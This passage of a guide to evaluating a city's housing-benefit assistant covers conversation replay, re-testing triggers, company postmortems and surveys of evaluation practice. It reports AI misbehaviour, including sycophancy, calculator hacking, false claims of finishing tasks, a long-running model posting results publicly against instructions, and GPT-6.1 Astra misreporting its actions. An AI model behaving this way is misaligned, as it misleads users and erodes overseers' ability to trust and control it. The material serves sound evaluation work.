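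The method is poorly suited to rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and still uses adversarial tests for such cases. The audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that is a single, fairly common behaviour. A city with 2,000 conversations a month can reliably detect only much more common failures than OpenAI can. If a failure occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a month's replay has only an 18 percent chance of containing it. If the replay shows no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15 percent. The city still needs its hand-written probes for serious but rare mistakes, such as telling a tenant to stop paying rent.

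Agents are harder to replay because a candidate model with access to live systems could delete a file or send a message during the test. OpenAI instead had another language model imitate the agents' tools, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with coding agents. This simulator could consult the original record, a copy of the code from the time, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only network services.

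In a test of the results' realism, a model saw one real and one simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had no extra information and 49.5 percent of the time when the simulator had all four sources, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's work with GPT-5.4, the rates of misconduct roughly matched the real ones. This match is encouraging, but it doesn't test a forecast for a new model, which may call tools the old one never used.

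The city's case is simpler because the city can keep a dated copy of the rules, let the candidate search that copy, and run the benefit calculator without saving anything. If the assistant could also submit claims, the replay would need a simulated version of the submission tool.

### What outsiders can reproduce

Only the developer has its production conversations, so in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute, WildChat. It contains a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who got free access and agreed to release their transcripts. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the failure rates with those in production.

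The estimates were rough but informative, with about 95 percent falling within a factor of 11 of the real rate. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, they were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent production data. WildChat messages also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in use, although people wrote those messages before the behaviour existed. Errors were about 37 times larger for six categories that the researchers associate with agents, such as claiming to have finished a task, than for the other categories. This is a good reason not to use old chats to assess agents.

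Outsiders also cannot see the hidden reasoning that OpenAI's graders could read. When the researchers withheld this reasoning, the average error for misconduct categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but estimates of how often models concealed uncertainty became about three times less accurate.

An outside group can therefore replay WildChat through any public endpoint and compare models. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 10,000 prompts and 15 models from four developers. They could compare their ranking of 11 of the models with results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations, and the two rankings were nearly the same. Their judge was an OpenAI model, which may have favoured other OpenAI models. A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

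Outsiders can't check their estimates against real failure rates, and they can't test a model before release unless the developer gives them access. They also may not be able to test the whole product. OpenAI replayed WildChat with the safety systems it uses around its models in ChatGPT, but a public endpoint may not include those systems. The city is better placed than most outsiders because it holds its own residents' conversations.

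### Consent and privacy

OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations only from users who allow it to use their data to improve its models. It excluded Temporary Chats, business customers, and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore apply only to the remaining conversations. Software removed account details and identifying information before the analysis, and the company published only aggregate results.

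The same problem could be worse for the city. People who ask about housing benefit write about debts, illness and separations, and those with the most sensitive cases may be the least willing to let the city reuse their messages. A replay would then leave out some of the residents whom a wrong answer could hurt most. Removing names may not be enough to protect privacy, since a message about twins on a houseboat could identify the family to people who know the area.

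The city should ask for permission separately from any claim for benefits and make clear that refusing will not affect the claim. It should also limit who can read the conversations and how long it keeps them. If the candidate model comes from a new vendor, a replay would send residents' words to a company they have never dealt with, so the permission should cover that too. For topics that residents prefer to keep private, caseworkers can invent conversations about similar problems.

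### Conversations that would have gone differently

A replay changes only one reply. Suppose a resident asked a question about a partner and the old model answered immediately, while the updated model would first have asked whether the partner had moved in permanently. The resident's next message would have been different, but the replay still uses the message that followed the old answer. A replay can therefore miss faults that build up over several turns, and it may penalise a model for not fitting into a conversation it would never have had.

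In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. That may not hold for an assistant that relies on follow-up questions. The city could replay opening messages, which the old model has not influenced, and report those results separately. It could also have caseworkers play residents in a few longer conversations.

Users also change what they ask. They give a more capable model harder tasks, and residents ask different questions after a new rule or a rent increase. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates often varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models, although edits to the system prompt and other adjustments may explain part of this. They suggest using the most recent conversations. For GPT-5.4, relying on its predecessor's conversations caused only modest errors, but both were chat models in the same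 product. If the city let its assistant submit claims for the first time, old conversations would contain few requests of that kind. The city therefore needs the comparison after release, and should repeat it once residents have had time to get used to the new version.

### When to start a new round

A new round can start on a fixed date, or after a system change, a drift alarm, or a user report. The table lists possible rules for the city, with invented dates and thresholds.

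| Trigger | Rule | First action |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | First Monday of each quarter | Run a full round with some new held-out probes, and replay recent conversations |
| Change to the model, prompt, search, rules or tools | Before residents get the new version, wherever possible | Run the full suite on the old and new versions |
| Drift alarm | 35 or fewer of 40 anchors pass on two days in a row, or the endpoint test detects a change | Rerun the anchors and check the logs for the city's own changes; run the full suite if the fall persists |
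| Reported failure | A caseworker confirms that a reply was wrong and could cost a resident money | Repeat the question five times and search for similar replies |

The calendar round is necessary because the other triggers work only when a problem is detected. How often to run it depends on cost and on how quickly a fault does harm. *PRISM* (2026) describes a system for business chatbots that reruns its full suite every day. If a test that used to pass now fails, the system writes a corrected prompt for the operator to review. Daily runs are affordable when scoring is automatic, but this rule would produce unnecessary corrections for an inconsistent assistant. With the ten unreliable anchors in the earlier example, on more than four days in five at least one probe that passed the day before would fail. Each unnecessary correction could also cause a regression.

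For planned changes, *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recommends that operators write down a required result for each category of risk and hold back any update that misses one. A coding assistant might need a 95 percent pass rate on database tasks but no security violations. The researchers tried the idea with only 25 prompts and chose their thresholds by intuition. They also saw a model pass all the tests for one database function and fail one of them the next day. They thought the model might have been changed without notice, but the failure could equally have been chance. The city should repeat any failed probe before it blames the vendor.

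Sometimes the city learns of a model change only after the vendor has made it. The city should then run the full suite immediately and be ready to switch to an older version or refer residents to caseworkers in the meantime. A fault in the vendor's servers may also change the model's behavior, as happened at Anthropic in 2025.

A single confirmed report is enough to start a round if the mistake is serious, whatever the average score. The team should turn the conversation into a probe, with the resident's permission or with the details changed, and add it to the tuning set. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that the model is answering correctly, because a resident who gets a plausible wrong answer may not discover the mistake for months.

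Triggers can also overlap. If the vendor updates the model during a run, the city should restart it, because otherwise the transcripts would come from two different models.

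## Published accounts of cycles that missed a failure

Large AI developers test their models far more thoroughly than a city could, but they still sometimes release changes that make the answers worse. OpenAI and Anthropic have described three such incidents in enough detail to show how each fault got past their tests.

### OpenAI's flattering update, April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal (a score the model is trained to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, or excessive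 agreement with the user.

OpenAI tested the update in four ways. It scored the model on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In-house experts spent time talking with the model. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. Results on the fixed questions generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that people liked the new version.

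No release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. The company says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and set up a chat channel to discuss the problem, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never became part of the formal test results.

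Users complained as soon as the update was out. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the update for up to five days.

The A/B test measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery. A larger test would have measured the same thing more precisely but would not have revealed the problem. The city would run a similar risk if it used residents' ratings to choose between two versions of its assistant, because a resident who is wrongly told she qualifies for a benefit will probably give the reply a thumbs-up.

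OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the update as overly flattering or agreeable, and its fuller account added that the model fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. A sycophancy test therefore needs a broad definition of sycophancy, because a test that looked only for compliments could pass a model that encourages a furious tenant to stop paying rent.

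Restoring the old version did not entirely solve the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called "the last couple of" updates too sycophantic, including the March version that the company restored. Comparing two versions can't reveal a fault they share, which is a good reason to set a fixed threshold as well.

Some evidence suggests that the later tests worked. The LessWrong essay *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes sycophancy results from the documentation for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. On a fixed set of messages, the score fell 64 percent, from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o model to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. Early measurements on live traffic showed drops of 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying users. The similar results suggest that the fixed test reflects what users experience, although both could contain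 the same errors if the same grader scored them. Tests for emotional reliance came later. OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance in April, but its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* lists it among the evaluation sets created for an update launched on October 3.

### Anthropic's server faults, August and September 2025

In the second incident, the faults were in the systems that run the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults:

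1. From August 5, some requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8 percent of the model's requests at first.
2. On August 25, a configuration error on some servers began to make models produce very unlikely tokens, such as Thai characters in a reply to an English question.
3. On August 25 or 26 (the company gives both dates), new code for choosing tokens exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for the chips. The most likely token sometimes disappeared from consideration. An earlier workaround had hidden this fault, and Anthropic removed it because it believed it had fixed the underlying cause.

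Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. These evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Users began to complain in early August, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the normal variation in feedback. On August 29, a routine change to how it spread requests across servers made the first fault much more common. Complaints spiked that day, but the company did not immediately connect them with the change. In the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those users had not reported.

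The growing number of complaints led Anthropic to investigate in late August. It deployed a fix for the routing error on September 4, which was 30 days after the error began, and finished the rollout on its own platforms on September 16. It reversed the configuration error on September 2. It withdrew the new token-selection code from Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and from Opus 3 on September 12.

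An average score could hardly have revealed the routing error in its early weeks. Let *q* be the share of requests that a fault affects, *s* the average score on a healthy server and *f* the average score on a faulty one. The overall average falls by

*q* × ( *s* − *f* )

On a scale from 0 to 100, *s* − *f* can't exceed 100 points, so with *q* at 0.008 the average can't fall by more than 0.8 points, even if every affected request fails completely. If the model normally scores 80, the limit is 0.64 points, and detecting a fall of that size would take roughly 60,000 probes per version if each version is tested with different probes. A fault that lowered the score on each affected request by ten points would lower the average by only 0.08 points, or by 1.6 points in the worst hour.

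Averages over requests also hide how a fault affects individual users. About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages were likely to reach the same server, so some people got bad replies repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

The calculation assumes that test requests reach the faulty servers as often as users' requests do. But this fault was in the step that assigns requests to servers. If a team sends its probes directly to a correctly configured test server, the probes skip that step, so *q* is zero and no number of them will reveal the fault. The compiler fault was also hard to reproduce outside live traffic. It appeared only with certain batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), and it could come or go depending on what had run before or whether debugging tools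 were on.

The city should therefore send its probes through the same public page that residents use. Even then, a small suite could miss a rare fault. If each of 120 probes had an independent 0.8 percent chance of reaching a faulty server, the chance that none reached it would be 38 percent. If the city sent them all in one session that stayed on one server, that chance would rise to about 99 percent. Spreading the probes over many sessions and several days makes a miss less likely.

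A narrow check can catch a fault that barely changes the average score. Anthropic has added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Replies to ordinary English questions almost never contain Thai script, so a single example is worth investigating. If corrupted text appeared in 0.8 percent of live replies, a random sample of 1,000 replies would almost certainly include at least one case.

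Anthropic also developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish a working system from a broken one. It promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and to build better tools for investigating complaints without sacrificing users' privacy.

### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

The third incident came from the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, traces a new wave of complaints to three changes.

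On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users had to wait so long that the program seemed frozen. On March 26, it made a change meant to reduce waiting time and cost by deleting the model's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program deleted the reasoning again at every later turn, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final reply, unless the task required more detail.

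Tests of the lower effort setting showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Anthropic accepted that tradeoff and later decided it had been wrong to do so. The caching bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by the company's own staff. Two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside the company, helped hide the bug. Anthropic tested the prompt line internally for several weeks and found no regressions on the evaluations it ran.

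Users had been complaining since early March, but at first neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the problems. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, the programmer benvanik (2026) had Claude analyse logs from 6,852 sessions and linked the decline in quality to a setting that hid the model's reasoning. An Anthropic engineer posting as bcherny replied that this setting changed only the display. If so, benvanik was right that quality had fallen but wrong about the cause. The city can expect similar reports from residents, who will notice a bad answer without knowing whether the search or the model caused it.

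Anthropic restored the higher effort setting on April 7, 34 days after lowering it, because of user feedback. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the caching bug, which it fixed on April 10, 15 days after introducing it. It investigated the prompt by removing one line at a time and running a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the length limits on April 20, four days after adding them.

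Anthropic does not report how many evaluations it ran or a margin of error for the 3 percent drop, and a large enough set of evaluations will usually include a false alarm. But the drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Removing the line also took little effort, so the decision seems sensible.

The caching bug also shows how a company can misjudge which conditions are unusual. Anthropic called sessions left idle for over an hour a corner case. Willison (2026), a programmer who uses Claude Code heavily, had 11 such sessions open and estimated that he spent more time prompting in sessions like these than in new ones. He is only one user, but a company can check its logs for how often people return to old sessions. The city can do the same before deciding whether its suite needs conversations that a resident resumes the next day.

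Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. Changes that might reduce the model's intelligence will get a longer trial period and a gradual release. More staff will use exactly the same version as the public.

Ordinary software tests are poorly suited to catching this kind of regression. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same model with 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent. Each release attempted the same 50 software repairs twice. The share solved ranged from 23 to 39 percent, with no significant trend. Every example of declining quality they documented had passed the project's automated checks. One release used 52 percent more tokens per task than a version released a day earlier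 but solved the same share of repairs.

Some of the variation in scores, from 23 to 39 percent, is probably noise. The two runs disagreed on about 12 percent of tasks, and that much disagreement would spread the scores of 35 identical releases over roughly 10 points. The evidence of rising cost is stronger, because token use trended clearly upward across the releases.

### Turning failures into new tests

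A company can limit the harm from a missed failure by giving a new model to a few people first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work on one task for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model sometimes went beyond its instructions, for instance by posting results publicly when told to post them only inside the company. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour.

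OpenAI paused access and used the observed failures to build new evaluations. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and it judged those they missed to be minor. The company restored limited access and had seen no serious cases several weeks later.

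OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in use. It gives no figures for this, and it also changed the training and monitoring, so the account can't show how much the evaluations contributed.

The city could build probes from incidents in a similar way. Suppose a resident resumes a conversation after a day and the assistant forgets that her partner has moved out. The team first reproduces the failure with the same delay, instructions and version of the rules, then runs the new probe several times on both the faulty and the repaired assistant. If both pass equally often, the probe does not detect the fault and needs rewriting.

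The team then writes variants about other topics and puts some in the held-out set, in case the repair works only for the original conversation. It also needs probes for which the opposite behaviour is correct, such as sycophancy probes in which the user is right. All these probes protect mainly against a repeat of the incident, so the team still has to look for new kinds of failure.

### Where each cycle failed

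| Case | Stage that failed | What went wrong | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Objective, probes and release decision | No release test covered sycophancy, and users' ratings outweighed testers' doubts | Up to 5 days |
| Routing error | Run and analysis | Evaluations did not cover live routing well enough, and their results were too noisy | 30 days until the first fix |
| Corrupted text | Scoring | No deployment test looked for unexpected characters | 8 days |
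| Compiler fault | Run | The fault appeared only under certain server conditions | About 10 days for Haiku 3.5 |
| Lower reasoning effort | Release decision | Tests showed a small loss, which Anthropic accepted | 34 days |
| Caching bug | Probes and run | Tests did not reveal the fault in resumed sessions, and internal experiments hid it | 15 days |
| Length limits | Probes | The original evaluations were too narrow | 4 days |
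| Long-running model | Probes | Existing evaluations did not capture failures that arose in long tasks | Limited internal use |

In most of these cases, the companies needed to test a different behaviour, test under different conditions or make a different decision with the results they had. More probes of the same kind would not have helped them.

User complaints helped uncover all the public failures. The city should therefore make it easy to report a bad answer and attach a reference number to each reply, so that staff can look up the model version, instructions and retrieved passages behind it. OpenAI did something similar for Codex, its coding agent. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that an improved feedback command let engineers trace a problematic conversation to the exact hardware that processed it.

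### The limits of company accounts

All three main accounts come from the company responsible, which has the best access to the evidence but also a reputation to protect. The New York Times interviews provide a partial outside check on the first incident. The other two accounts rest largely on internal records that outsiders can't inspect.

A company can also miss a cause while investigating in good faith. In October 2025, Tibo and the Codex team looked into complaints about Codex, ran evaluations on every version from 0.40 onwards, and found several small problems but no single large one. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the outside developer johnzfitch later identified a fault that had been present since version 0.43. On some computers, Codex removed settings that other programs needed to find fast mathematical software, and one calculation took 11 times as long as it should have. OpenAI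 merged the developer's fix on January 9, 2026, 100 days after the first affected release. The earlier evaluations may have missed the fault because it occurred only on certain set-ups.

Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. OpenAI says it should have paid more attention to the testers who felt that GPT-4o was off, but does not report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they had doubts about half of all updates, blocking every update they doubted would have stopped many good releases. The city could ask its caseworkers to record their doubts before every release, then check how often those doubts predict real problems.

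Broader data suggest that monitors often miss failures in AI services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that people, not automated monitors, detected 38.3 percent of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7 percent in its other services. The AI services also had more false alarms (11.0 percent against 3.8 percent). But only 14.5 percent of the AI incidents involved invalid outputs, and most involved poor performance or failed deployments, so these figures are weak evidence about how often monitors miss wrong answers.

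Companies rarely disclose the failures they catch before release, but OpenAI did so in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Citing a Wall Street Journal article, Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. The decision fits the company's 2025 promise to let bad behaviour block a launch. The same month, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary system for disclosing such behaviour, with six initial reports.

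The city can keep a more complete record of its own assistant by noting, for every confirmed fault, whether a test found it before release, a monitor found it afterwards or a resident reported it. If tests caught 12 faults in a year and residents found another eight (invented figures), the tests caught at most 60 percent of all faults, because some may remain undiscovered.

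## Surveys of practice and the contents of a usable report

The city can use the record of its own faults to judge how well its cycle works, but it needs surveys and reviews of how people evaluate AI systems to learn whether other operators do any better. These show that many evaluators skip steps the city would need, and that published results often lack details readers would need.

### Six studies of practice

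NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked experts what makes it hard to monitor AI systems after release, and published their answers in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues). *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews whether academic benchmarks measure what they are supposed to measure (their construct validity). In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed and interviewed teams that run agents. In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed companies that sell AI products. A May 2026 study of evaluation software by Zhao and colleagues shows which features the tools offer.

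The sixth source, AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, describes the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a Singapore government agency, launched the pilot in February 2025. The pilot paired 16 testing specialists with 17 organisations across 10 industries that had deployed applications, according to *Singapore's global AI testing pilot shifts from models to real-world uses* (Damazo-Santos, 2025).

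| Subject | Sample and method | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (NIST AI 800-4) | Three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33, 26 and 157 people, about 200 of them from outside government; two reviewers sorted their comments by theme, along with excerpts from 87 papers | Ordinary users, who were not among the roles listed for the largest workshop |
| Evaluation software | Documentation and code of 57 tools, and 16,560 problems reported by users | Private in-house tools and less popular public ones |
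| Academic benchmarks | 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, reviewed by 29 experts | Company benchmarks without peer review |
| Agents in use | 306 survey responses, including 86 about agents in production or pilots, and 20 case studies, from April to November 2025 | Teams that gave up on their agents, and most regions outside the Americas in the case studies |
| AI products | Survey of 27 companies | Public bodies that buy AI instead of selling it |
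| Singapore's pilot | 17 live applications, each tested with a specialist | Organisations without a specialist's help |

### Where the studies agree

Many evaluators are unsure what to measure. Participants in NIST's workshops complained that they had no standards to monitor against, did not know which measurements mattered and had no plan for responding to anomalies. Seven of the 27 companies surveyed by Lu and colleagues had no explicit evaluation criteria. Of the academic benchmarks, 78 percent came with a definition of what they measured, but Bean and colleagues judged nearly half of those definitions contested.

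Singapore's pilot suggests why a general standard would only partly solve this problem. According to TechNode Global, the pilot found that risks depend on the industry, use, culture, language and organisation, and are hard to narrow down to specific tests. The pilot recommended involving subject experts throughout. A standard could specify how the city should record a test, but only someone who knows housing benefit would think to include a question about a houseboat.

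In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 74 percent of teams had people check outputs, 52 percent used a model judge and 42 percent used fixed rules. The researchers say teams relied "primarily" on people, but respondents could choose several methods, so the figures show only which methods teams used, not how much they relied on each. Only 31 teams answered the question, so even if they were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 74 percent figure would run from about 57 to 86 percent.

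Fifteen of the 20 teams in the case studies had no set of test cases with expected answers and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring instead. With 120 probes and an answer key, the city would be ahead of most of them. The city also needs the probes more, because its assistant replies directly to residents, while many of those teams have an expert approve the agent's suggestions. Where a team did use a model judge, people always reviewed some of its judgments. Two teams sent experts the judge's low-confidence cases and a random sample of the others, which is a sensible way to look for mistakes in the judge's high-confidence cases.

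Few evaluators report uncertainty. Only 16 percent of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Of the 57 software tools, 55 can calculate an average or similar summary, but only 13 can estimate its uncertainty. Teams can do that calculation in a spreadsheet, so the tool count doesn't show how many skip it. The 16 percent figure is approximate because two reviewers who read the same 46 benchmark papers reached only moderate agreement on average (0.52 on a scale like kappa), although they probably found it easier to agree on whether a paper contained a statistical test than on whether a definition was contested.

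Updates are another common weakness. Seventeen of the 27 companies had little confidence that model updates improved their products, and 19 had developers do the testing as a side task. Some teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues kept old models running because newer ones broke their agents. Zhao and colleagues found that only five of the 57 tools could alert a user to a regression and only four could sample production conversations. Reporting was the least supported stage, and fewer than half of the tools had even its most common feature, a dashboard.

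There is no agreed standard for how often to test. Participants in NIST's workshops asked whether "continuous" monitoring really means continuous, and whether a date or an event should start a new evaluation. Rao and colleagues list these as open questions, along with when to stop re-evaluating a model. The city's quarterly rounds and drift alarms are one reasonable choice.

Workshop participants repeatedly raised the cost of computing and staff time, and the difficulty of hiring people with the right skills. Some thought organisations would skip monitoring unless it became cheaper. Setting up the tools adds to the cost. About 41 percent of the reported problems in the software study arose while users connected models, data and judges, and only 8 percent came from code that calculated the wrong result. The city should allow time for this work before its first round. It also can't rely on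 cheap feedback forms, since one participant warned that people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

The NIST study also found a difference between practitioners and researchers. Workshop participants talked more about how people interact with AI systems, while a larger share of the excerpts from papers concerned security. Researchers may have neglected problems that operators see every day, although the reviewers' choice of papers could also explain some of the difference.

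### What the surveys can't show

None of the six studies asked people like the city's residents whether they had received a wrong answer. Small public bodies are also hard to find in the samples. Participants were interested enough in evaluation to attend a workshop, answer a survey or submit an application for testing, so ordinary practice may well be worse than these figures suggest. Pan and colleagues ask readers to treat their results as qualitative evidence rather than fixed estimates of how common each practice is. That caution seems right for the other surveys too, particularly since most of the data are from 2025 or earlier.

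Singapore's pilot comes closest to showing which practices work because it tested real applications. It also usefully shifted attention from the safety of models to the reliability of whole applications. AI Verify Foundation notes that connecting a model to existing data and systems adds places where something can fail. According to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, the organisers concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting results. But the pilot did not compare these applications with similar ones tested without experts. The organisers have since produced a voluntary starter kit for testing, and OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes a continuing programme that has paired deployers with testers since July 7, 2025.

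### What published results leave out

An evaluation is of little use to a reader who can't tell what the score means. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, worked out what evaluators should report and then checked how much of it they do report. Two reviewers extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers. The researchers also interviewed people who run evaluations or use them in policy work. (The abstract mentions ten interviews, but the list of participants has twelve.)

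They sorted the recommendations into five categories:

1. Design covers the goal, the construct and the evidence of validity.
2. Before execution covers the protocol, scoring, held-out items and precautions against contamination.
3. Execution covers logs, settings and any changes made during the run.
4. Lifecycle covers access to the data, later use and maintenance.
5. Reporting and publication covers what evaluators disclose and whether others can repeat the work.

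The researchers turned part of this framework into a schema, a fixed set of fields that software can fill in from public sources. It traces each score through up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite index, a single benchmark, a part of that benchmark and a metric. For example, the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH refers to accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as published by Artificial Analysis. The city's "83 percent" needs to be broken down in the same way, because it combines covered questions with uncovered ones.

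Each card then covers four concerns. Reproducibility is whether the record includes the basic settings needed to repeat the test. Completeness is the share of the schema's 28 fields that contain information. Provenance is whether the developer or somebody else reported the score. Comparability is whether scores from different sources or set-ups agree. Technical readers can see the names of the missing settings, while policymakers read in their summary only that nobody documented how the model was prompted.

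By June 2026, the database held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting. Most lacked both the temperature and the maximum output length. None of the records for agents included the plan or limits for the evaluation. Both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For these pairs, the outside evaluators filled in 16.6 percent of the basic fields on average, and the developers filled in none.

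The median benchmark had only three of the schema's 28 fields completed (10.7 percent). This figure probably exaggerates the problem. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card in the database from which the software takes its descriptions. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a card were 93 percent complete and the rest were 11 percent complete. Some of the missing information may therefore exist in papers that the software has not processed. A missing temperature setting also matters less for reasoning models that allow only one value.

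Independent checks were rare, as 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. In 94 of the 181 groups of comparable scores from different organisations, the scores differed by more than the 5-point threshold. The threshold ignores sampling error, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Others are too large for that, such as those between three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, which ranged from 84.7 to 98.9 percent.

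A complete card can still describe a poor test. The researchers warn that developers could present a high completeness score as a sign of quality, when it shows only that they documented their work. The schema makes the uncertainty fields optional, which makes old results easier to include, but the city should require an interval in its own reports.

### A report for the housing-benefit assistant

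The city's report has to help a councillor decide about the update and let a technician repeat the test. This example uses invented figures, some from earlier rounds of analysis.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to replace the current model with the vendor's update. Threshold, set before the run: at least 36 of 40 uncovered questions. Recommendation: do not release the update yet. The current model also misses the threshold, so add a warning to the page and repair the instructions. |
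| Construct | Reliability, definition 1.0. The assistant states the rule in force when the published rules answer a question. Otherwise it gives no ruling and refers the resident to a caseworker. |
| Suite version | Suite 3.0, with 80 covered and 40 uncovered questions. Thirty of the 120 probes are held out. Answer key dated September 1, corrected September 12. |
| Protocol | Both models ran from September 8 to 10 through the public page, with live settings and one run per probe. The annex lists model versions, prompts and search settings. Two caseworkers scored the replies without seeing model names. On the update's replies, they agreed on 112 of 120 (κ = 0.76) and settled the rest together. |
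| Results, with 95 percent intervals | Update: 73 of 80 covered questions (85 to 97 percent) and 29 of 40 uncovered (59 to 86). Current model: 72 of 80 (83 to 97) and 27 of 40 (53 to 82). |
| Failure types | Among the update's 15 failures on tuning probes: seven stretched rules ("Mooring fees normally count as rent"), two outdated sources (last year's savings limit), two rulings after an empty search (a deadline for reporting a partner), one misreading, one disguised refusal and two errors in the answer key. |
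| Changes since the last round | New model from the vendor, ten new held-out probes and a clearer rubric item on rulings. The current model passed 34 of the 40 anchor probes in both rounds. |
| Limits | English only, with single questions written by caseworkers. The mix of topics does not match what residents ask. One run per probe can't show whether answers are consistent. One of ten randomly chosen passes cited the wrong rule. |

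The decision comes first because it determines how much the other fields matter. The most important finding here is that neither model declines often enough.

The report should also state that the update originally passed 71 covered questions and that the total rose to 73 when the team corrected two outdated answers in the answer key. A reader who discovers an unexplained change may suspect the team of inflating the score. The team should also recheck every reply about the amended rules, including those that passed, because an outdated key can mark an outdated reply as correct.

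Examples help a councillor judge how serious the failures are. "Seven stretched rules" means little without the reply about mooring fees. Each example should have a reference number that leads to the full transcript, with personal details removed if it came from a real conversation.

### Turning an overclaim into a qualified claim

The last field is the claim that the evidence supports. Suppose a first draft contains this sentence:

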